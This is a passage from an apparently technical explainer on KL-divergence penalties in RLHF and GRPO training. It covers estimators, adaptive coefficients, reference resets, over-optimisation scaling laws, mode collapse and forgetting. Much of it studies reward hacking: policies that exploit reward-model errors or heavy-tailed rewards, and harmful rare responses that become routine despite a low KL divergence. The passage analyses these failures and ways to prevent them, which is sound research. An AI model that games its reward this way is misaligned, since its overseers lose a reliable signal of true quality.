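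These gains are harder to interpret than the collapses because some of the gap may come from the strength of the penalty. The same β produces different amounts of divergence under different gradients, and lower values of β generally did better in these experiments. However, using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient, also beat using k3 in the loss alone, and this supports the explanation based on gradients. All of these runs used rewards from checking answers, so they do not show which arrangement best protects against errors in a learned reward model.

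Zhang and Ba argue that for reasoning tasks the penalty belongs in the loss, with a corrected estimator that penalises each token only for its own divergence. In the concert example, "It" would then account for 0.2 nats instead of 2.3. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a penalty on the whole response counts the divergence of all the later tokens against the first one. Zhang and Ba consider this unhelpful when responses are long and rewards are reliable. However, their version optimises a different objective, since it ignores the way an early token can lead to text that is unlikely under the reference model. With a learned reward model, that link seems worth keeping, because an early token can also lead to nonsense that scores highly.

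*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a fix available in the training library verl, an option that reports the value of k3 while using the gradient of k2. But *What Broke & Why*, a collection of practical lessons published in November 2026, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still differentiates k3 in the loss. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt a fix, and recording which estimator each run uses and whether it is in the reward or the loss.

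Even the correct arrangements are exact only when the current policy generates the responses. In many large training runs, one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. Shah and colleagues tested this kind of setup and found that training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

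### A fixed coefficient or a target divergence

The estimate also helps with choosing β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β during training:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

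new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The clip function limits the error e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and the gain of 0.1 sets how strongly β responds to it. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. At 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Below 4.8 nats, β drops by 2% per update. Doubling β takes 35 consecutive updates at the maximum rate, so one noisy estimate has little effect.

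With a fixed β, the weight on the KL penalty stays constant, and the divergence from the reference model depends on training. A controller can instead adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. If a new reward model doubles every score, a fixed β becomes half as strong relative to the reward, whereas the controller can raise β until the divergence returns to the target. Targets also make it easier to compare the quality of two reward models or algorithms, since both can be compared at the same divergence from the reference model.

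The drawback of a target is that the controller adjusts β to reach it whether or not the added divergence improves the policy. If the policy has made all the worthwhile improvements by 3 nats and the target is 6, the controller keeps lowering β, which lets small or spurious gains in reward outweigh the penalty. With a fixed β, the policy can stay at 3 nats.

### The penalty and the limit on each update

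PPO and GRPO also restrict how much the policy changes in each round of training. They generate a batch of responses with the current policy and may then update the weights on it several times. Estimates from that batch become unreliable once the new policy differs too much from the one that generated it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the GRPO objective with both a clipped ratio between the new policy and the previous one and a separate KL penalty towards the reference model.

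With a clipping range of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.30 brings no further benefit in that round once it reaches 0.36. The next round starts from 0.36 and has a limit of 0.432. A token that starts at 0.03 could reach almost 0.19 after ten rounds without exceeding the limit in any of them. Because clipping only restricts the change in each round, a run can take small, stable steps and still drift far towards text that the reward model overrates. The reference penalty instead depends on the total distance from the starting model.

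PPO also has a version that replaces clipping with a second KL penalty, which measures divergence from the previous policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, build on this idea. They argue that the two safeguards increasingly conflict as training proceeds, because the policy has to stay close to both the original model and its own latest version, and these move apart. Their objective combines both penalties under one coefficient, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

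E[ A(x, y) ] − β · [ w · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − w) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

Here π_0 is the original model, π_t is the current policy before the update, and A is the advantage, a response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the models, proportional to π_0^w · π_t^(1−w), so the effective reference model partly follows the policy. If a response has a probability of 0.001 under π_0 and 0.1 under π_t, an even blend (w = 1/2) gives it 0.01 before rescaling.

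He and colleagues added both penalties to PPO and trained a model to be helpful. A language model judge preferred its responses to the original model's 88.4% of the time without PPO's clipping and 90.4% with it, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. Their final method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression, replaces PPO with supervised learning on the policy's own responses, giving more weight to those with a high advantage and those that are likely under the original model.

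The blend also makes the penalty weaker than β suggests. If every update reached its exact optimum, repeated updates would converge to the original model tilted by exp(r / (wβ)), which is the optimal policy for the standard objective with a coefficient of wβ. With w = 0.5, the effective coefficient is half of β. He and colleagues found more reward at equal divergence, which a weaker penalty alone would not explain. An exponentially tilted policy earns the highest possible reward for its divergence, so the improvement must come from getting closer to that optimum than standard PPO does.

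### Choosing and resetting the reference model

According to Lambert, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The choice matters because the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses, including any flaws in those odds. Samuel and colleagues wanted a model that wrote natural Norwegian, so they avoided machine-translated responses. They started from a model trained on Norwegian text and fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations before reinforcement learning. In 67.5% of comparisons, native speakers found its writing more fluent than that of a model fine-tuned on translated responses, even though the reward did not directly target fluency. The team attributes this mainly to training on the policy's own responses,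 with the KL penalty as an additional safeguard.

The reference model can be reset during training by replacing it with a copy of the current policy. This returns the measured divergence to zero and lets the policy move further from the original reference. If training converges before each reset, the tilt formula implies that each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so n rounds produce the same policy as a single round with a coefficient of β/n.

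In the four-response example, one round at β = 2 gives the repetitive string a probability of 0.7%. Four such rounds, with the reference model reset to the current policy between rounds, are equivalent to one round at β = 0.5 and give it 51.5%. No round moves the policy by more than 0.32 nats, but the final policy diverges from the original model by 3.13 nats. Anyone who uses resets should therefore also keep the original model and measure the divergence from it.

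In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that resets improved results when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They attribute this to the path training takes. In their experiments, resets led to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on its reward and where the reward model was more accurate. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions instead of discrete tokens and does not rule out flat regions where the reward model is inaccurate.

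Zhang and Ba replace the occasional reset with a reference model that is a moving average of the policy's weights, so it follows the policy with a delay. This reference model and their estimator together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8% with standard GRPO to 53.9%. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining several sources, a 3-billion-parameter model with access to a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8%. A program can check the answers to these tasks, so a moving reference model is less risky than it would be with a learned reward model, whose errors the policy could keep exploiting as the reference model followed it.

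## What the penalty trades between reward and language quality

Each value of β has an optimal policy. Plotting the average proxy reward of these policies against their KL divergence from the reference model gives one curve, and plotting their true reward instead gives a second.

The slope of the proxy reward curve at each point is β, because at the optimum a little more divergence raises the proxy reward by as much as it raises the penalty. As β falls, each additional nat of divergence adds less proxy reward than the one before. In the four-response example, the true reward peaks at 1.43 near β = 1.25, then drops sharply as β falls further and the policy shifts its probability to the overrated repetitive string.

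### How researchers trace the curve

Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The reward was the log-odds that a passage was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each one by exp(r/β), which estimates the optimal policy's reward and divergence without training the policy. This works only for small divergences. At 10 nats, a typical response from the optimal policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference model, so a sample from the reference model contains very few such responses.

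For larger divergences, researchers train policies at several values of β, or record reward and divergence during a single run. The measured reward can be lower than the best possible at that divergence. After 2 million continuations, Ziegler and colleagues' policies earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum for their divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap.

Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.84 nats for 16 responses and 5.91 nats for 1,000.

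The curve often starts out like a square root. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short argument for this shape. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then for any positive number t

gain in average reward ≤ KL / t + t · σ² / 2

Choosing t to minimise the right-hand side gives an upper limit of σ · √(2 · KL) on the gain in reward. The tilted policy reaches this limit exactly, so doubling its gain takes four times the divergence. With σ = 1, it gains 2 units of reward at 2 nats (β = 0.5) and 4 units at 8 nats (β = 0.25). The limit applies to the reward that training optimises, and the change in true reward can be much worse.

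### Over-optimisation experiments from 2019 to 2022

In their main style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used the controller described earlier to hold the divergence near 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of about 24 tokens. Labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time for description and 88% for sentiment. Prose could therefore stay readable at a divergence of 10 nats, while the run without a penalty ended in strings of upbeat words. The team noted that text became less natural as the divergence grew, but they did not ask labelers to judge policies at increasing divergences.

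In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of values of β against an early version of their reward model, and labelers compared the results with summaries written by people. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human judgement. The policy furthest from the reference policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token because the task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

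The problem also occurred with a reward that was not learned. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard score that counts overlapping words with a human-written summary. Quality again rose and then fell, and it peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping these curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score counted as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

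Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Small changes in b have large effects. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.40, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. With b = 0.35, it peaks at 2.24, at 41 nats. In the experiments, a stayed almost the same across reward models while b fell steadily as they got larger, so larger reward models gave a higher peak at a larger KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

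The proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d, though the team found no formula that fitted it well. They attribute the gap between the two scores to two kinds of error in the reward model. Random noise wastes part of the optimisation, but if the noise is normally distributed, the true reward still rises as a fixed fraction of the proxy. Errors with heavy tails behave differently. They think the eventual decline comes mainly from the reward model's failure on text unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after the extra length has stopped helping.

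A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so it did not over-optimise sooner.

### A better curve or an earlier stop

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, they varied β and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the gold score level off earlier, at a point the run without a penalty also passed through. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

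In this setup, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This fits the theory, since the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. But the gold score at that divergence was no higher, so the extra proxy reward apparently came from the reward model's errors rather than from better text.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift from the starting model in every run. Even if the finding holds generally, a penalty has a practical advantage over early stopping, because it can hold the policy at a chosen distance from the starting model without anyone knowing when to end the run. However, the right distance cannot be determined from the proxy score.

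The experiments also show that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without any gain, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially.

### What later work changed

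Over-optimisation also affects methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to policies' win rates, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their responses. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

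Gao and colleagues had found that more comparison data helped, but not by what rule. Aouad and colleagues propose one:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of N normally distributed rewards grows only like √(2 log N). The data don't support moving further from the reference model than a divergence of about log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful divergence.

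They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The tests used a gold model instead of people, and best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference model instead of trained policies.

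*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) reports a higher peak gold score than standard training reaches, using a modified reward and no KL penalty. The method minimises the policy's worst regret over a range of reward models close to the learned one, where regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward model. In practice this adds a small bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Optimising the worst-case reward, a more familiar kind of caution, reached only 0.79, which suggests that guarding against errors in the reward can lower the gold score more than the errors themselves do.

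The combined penalty of He and colleagues also earned more reward than PPO at the same divergence, and its advantage grew with the divergence. Changing β alone moved Gao and colleagues' policies along one curve of reward against divergence, but changing the reward or the reference model can apparently shift the curve.

### Fluency and fit to human text

"Language quality" can refer to fluency, to how closely text resembles human writing, to variety, or to skills from earlier training. KL divergence is related to all of these and measures none of them directly. Splitting it into two parts shows why:

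KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses) − (entropy of the policy)

The KL divergence from the reference model depends on how improbable the policy's text is under that model and on the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are. A policy can therefore have a high divergence because it writes strange text or because it writes ordinary text with little variety.

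In the four-response example, suppose a policy always gives the ordinary reply. The first part of its divergence is 0.51 nats, compared with 0.90 for the reference model's own responses, so by this measure the policy's text is more typical than the reference model's. Its total divergence is still 0.51 nats because its entropy is zero.

The KL penalty helps protect fluency, but KL divergence is a poor measure of it. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from their final models for coherence, accuracy and coverage. The models trained with human feedback outscored the supervised ones on all three, even though the supervised model was the reference and so had a divergence of zero by definition.

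Perplexity, the usual measure of fit to human text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Researchers use it in two ways. The first is to measure how well another model predicts the policy's text, which corresponds to the first part of the formula if that model is the reference. Repetitive or bland text can have very low perplexity by this measure. The second is to measure how well the policy predicts text written by people. If human text followed the reference model's distribution exactly, the policy's average loss on it would exceed the reference model's by KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward divergence, which the usual penalty does not control. A policy that assigns zero probability to a common answer has infinite perplexity on text containing that answer.

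Perplexity also poorly predicts what readers prefer once a model is reasonably good. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their trained models, labelers chose the one with the higher log-probability under the supervised model no more than half the time. The reward models matched the labelers' choices 62% of the time. This matters for risk-averse methods too, since Risk-Averse RLHF uses perplexity to evaluate its models' text.

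### Diversity

The entropy term gives the policy some incentive to vary its responses, but it counts every difference in wording. A model can keep a high entropy by phrasing one argument in thousands of ways, even after it has stopped using any other.

When an answer checker assigns the rewards, all correct answers earn the same reward, so if the reference model uses one method for 95% of its correct solutions and another for 5%, the optimal policy uses them in the same proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that when rewards are equal or β is low, both the usual penalty and forward KL tend to define target distributions concentrated on few outputs. If they are right, the optimal policy can itself lack diversity, and a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

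The paper's remedy is to change the rewards. For the rarer method to become as common as the other, its solutions need a bonus of β times the logarithm of 19, or about 2.9β. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports that rescaling rewards to spread probability over all high-reward regions improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. The rescaling worked with either direction of KL, neither of which was enough alone.

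*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it. Without a penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so two outcomes worth 1 and 0.9 would occur 53% and 47% of the time. The KL term is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only sets how closely the policy follows the reference model. The method depends on bad outcomes receiving almost no reward, because many mediocre ones could otherwise take up most of the probability.

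Losing variety measurably hurts performance on reasoning tasks when a model gets several attempts at each problem. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model does better with one attempt per problem. With ten, it still solves 50%, while the second solves 99.4%. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training with checkable rewards often improves single-attempt accuracy but worsens multi-attempt results. It attributes this to objectives that use reverse KL or no divergence term, and proposes using other divergences.

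These proposals use forward KL in two roles. As a penalty towards the reference model, it is easy to estimate because anyone can sample from that model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead considers forward KL towards the *target*, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Reverse KL towards this target is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake, so it can't be used. Forward KL is finite as long as the policy gives every correct answer some probability, and it favors covering all of them.

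*Beyond Mode Collapse* objects that forward KL requires samples from the target, which are generally unavailable. With a checker, though, one can obtain them by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping the correct ones. On average, this takes four draws per sample if the reference model succeeds 25% of the time, but 1,000 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

### Penalties that grow faster

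Other divergences could help with over-optimisation as well as diversity. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a broad family that includes both directions of KL. One member adds a chi-squared term, the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio x = π(y) / π_ref(y). The optimal ratio for each response then satisfies the second of these equations instead of the first:

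Usual penalty: log x = (r − c) / β

With the chi-squared term: log x + 2x = (r − c) / β

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the usual penalty x grows exponentially with the reward, but the 2x term slows this to roughly linear growth once x is large. The four-response example shows how much difference that makes:

| | Usual penalty, β = 0.5 | With chi-squared, β = 0.5 | With chi-squared, β = 0.25 |
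|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 10.4% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Very good reply | 38.2% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Repetitive string | 51.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Mean true reward | −0.68 | 1.45 | 1.58 |

The chi-squared penalty is stronger than the usual one at the same β, but that only partly explains its higher reward. The usual penalty cannot exceed a true reward of 1.43 at any β, while the chi-squared penalty reaches 1.58. It can favor the very good reply over the ordinary one without multiplying the rare string's probability by hundreds. It would also limit the probability of a rare but brilliant answer just as much.

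Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chi-squared mixture reduced over-optimisation. They prove that online training can learn efficiently with many divergences. The proofs assume that the true reward is among the candidates the algorithm considers, so they offer little help in choosing a divergence for a reward model with systematic errors.

### Skills kept from earlier training

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage abilities a model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, starting from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better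 than supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the *new* task. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96, meaning that the divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting, but that figure comes from a small image-recognition network. For the language models, R² was 0.71. Reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well in the image task, with an R² of 0.93.

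Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of the model's own responses. Raising the probability of correct responses that the model already produces keeps it close to where it started, while training it to imitate someone else's solutions can move it arbitrarily far away. They prove that, for success-or-failure rewards and under certain conditions, training converges to the policy closest to the original model, in KL terms, among those that always succeed. If the original model solves a problem 25% of the time, that policy is 1.39 nats away.

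Two further experiments support the explanation. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, so learning from mistakes did not explain why GRPO preserved the old skills. In the image task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Evidence from other language models is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO led to less forgetting and less divergence, but the correlation between the two was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Some models that diverged more forgot less. Each estimate came from 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the mismatch.

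Neither result shows that adding a KL penalty preserves skills. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one, and InstructGPT got worse at some language tests despite being trained with one. The penalty is computed only on the training prompts, so it does not directly constrain what the model does on other tasks.

### Training without a penalty

In 2025, several teams removed the KL penalty when training reasoning models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used plain PPO with a simple rule for checking answers. Its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's comparable model on two mathematics tests and one science test with a tenth as many training steps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of projects to train reasoning models, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the recipes that removed the penalty.

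With a checker there is less over-optimisation to prevent, and the penalty can obstruct these projects' goals. According to the survey, Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests suggested that the penalty held back the growth of response length, and long chains of reasoning were a large part of the improvement. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. If the training code sums the penalty over the whole response, the longer response loses a full unit of reward at β = 0.01, as much as a correct answer typically earns.

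The survey's clearest comparison comes from Skywork-OR1, a project that trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. With it, the divergence soon fell towards zero and scores on a competition mathematics test stopped improving. The penalty probably caused this stall by pulling the policy back during training before rare successes could add up, since the optimal policy alone does not explain it. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of success by exp(1/β). On a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. The objective therefore leaves plenty of room to improve at the small values of β in common use.

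Other projects, including Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also reported substantial gains. Their results show that a penalty need not prevent progress, but not that it contributed to the gains. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a more direct test from 2026. TMax is a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. TMax's developers found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

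By then the main source of instability had changed. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the software that generates its responses can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens than the software that trains it. TMax's training was stable below 5 turns and became increasingly unstable above 10. Lambert writes that the pressing problem for such systems is drift from the policy that generated the data, not from the original model. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore exclude tokens from an update when the two sets of probabilities differ too much. This protects training but, like PPO's clipping, doesn't limit how far the model can move from the original in total.

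## Failures that a small divergence still allows

KL divergence is an average, so it can be low even when the policy produces a harmful response far more often than the reference model does.

### How common a rare response can become

Take any kind of response, such as one that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Let q be its total probability under the reference model and p its total probability under the policy. The divergence then splits into three parts:

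KL(π ‖ π_ref) = [ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] + p · KL_in + (1 − p) · KL_out

KL_in compares the two models' distributions among the dangerous responses only, and KL_out does the same for all the others. Neither can be negative, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A policy meets this bound exactly if it keeps the reference model's odds within each group and changes only the split between the groups. The table gives the largest p that each divergence allows.

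| Probability under the reference model | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 91% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 48% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 32% |

Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of six nats in one of their style tasks. A policy that meets this target can still give a particular response almost half the time, even if the reference model gives it only once in a million samples. Making the response a thousand times rarer in the reference model lowers that limit surprisingly little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the response's probability under the reference model.

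These figures are limits, and a policy approaches them only if the reward favors the response. Under the exponential tilt at β = 0.1, a response that starts at one in a million needs a reward advantage of 0.94 units to reach 1.2%, and 1.38 units to reach 48%. If a reward error is just large enough to make a harmful response noticeable, an increase of less than half a unit is therefore enough to make the response routine.

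Training also averages the divergence over prompts. Suppose a policy copies the reference model on 999 prompts out of 1,000, and on the last one always gives a response that the reference model would give one time in a million. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average is only 0.014. A developer who tracks the average would probably miss the change.

Faults that the reference model already has add nothing to the penalty. If the reference model recommends the dangerous dose 5% of the time, a policy that does the same has a divergence of zero. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a similar limit for training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. A bound on the average divergence limits the rate of accepted errors only relative to the reference model's rate, so it guarantees a low rate only if both the bound and the reference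 model's rate are low. The penalty can even undo progress. If a right and a wrong answer earn the same reward, the penalty pulls their odds back to the reference model's, even if the policy has come to prefer the right one.

### Rewards with heavy tails

A one-in-a-million response has little effect on the average reward if its score is only a few units too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when rare responses can have enormous errors. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails.

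The main theorem of "Catastrophic Goodhart" applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. For any target average proxy reward, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence from that model, however small, some policy meets both.

The proof constructs a policy that raises the average score while staying close to the reference model. The policy raises the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t from q, its value under the reference model, to c/t, and keeps their relative odds. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, and the divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises while the gain remains.

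For example, let the reference model exceed a score of t with probability 1/t³, and set c = 10. Each of these policies adds about 15 units to the average reward:

| Threshold t | Reference model's probability above t | Policy's probability above t | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

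If the reward had an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the same construction would need about one nat of KL divergence for each unit of reward gained, no matter how high the threshold t.

The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normaliser Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is then infinite however large β is, so the regularised objective has no maximum.

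If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero divergence from the reference model earns almost the same true reward as that model. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the policy is no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row of the table, the reference model produces the high-scoring responses once in a billion attempts, so a run that starts from it would almost certainly never sample one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also note that text of limited length has a maximum score, so no real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed. Capping the reward removes the problem, but it can misstate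 the goal when very large values are legitimate, as with a trading agent's profits.

A second theorem gives conditions under which over-optimisation does not ruin the result. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty's weight β falls, so a weaker penalty is eventually better.

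Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with variance 4, and all other responses have none. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tails are light. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for score never raises the average true reward above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the mediocre group the better responses still score slightly higher, which takes it to 1.)

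### What reward models' scores look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama responses matter more here because no one would use random tokens as a reference model.

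Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also reports an automated search for text that Starling scores highly. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under that model. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain 0.019 units of reward (the paper prints 0.026, which does not follow from its own figures) and diverge from the chat model by about 13.3 nats. At any ordinary β, the KL penalty would exceed that gain. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out higher scores.

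Later measurements mostly agree about the tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from a newer 8-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were lopsided and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve in all nine additional cases it plotted. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

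Zhang and colleagues therefore had to create heavy tails to study them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the training reward generally kept rising.

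They propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the policy's average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm, so very large ratios raise it much more. For the three policies in the table above, the order-2 divergence is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4 nats, rising with the threshold while KL falls towards zero. In the experiments, higher orders gave a steadier relation between the training reward and the stronger model's score. These results are good evidence about what a penalty does when tails are heavy, but they do not show that ordinary reward models need the change.

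Light tails do not guarantee safety, because the error may depend on quality. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score thousands of answers to mathematics problems. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 tabulated combinations of reward model and answer set, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of them.

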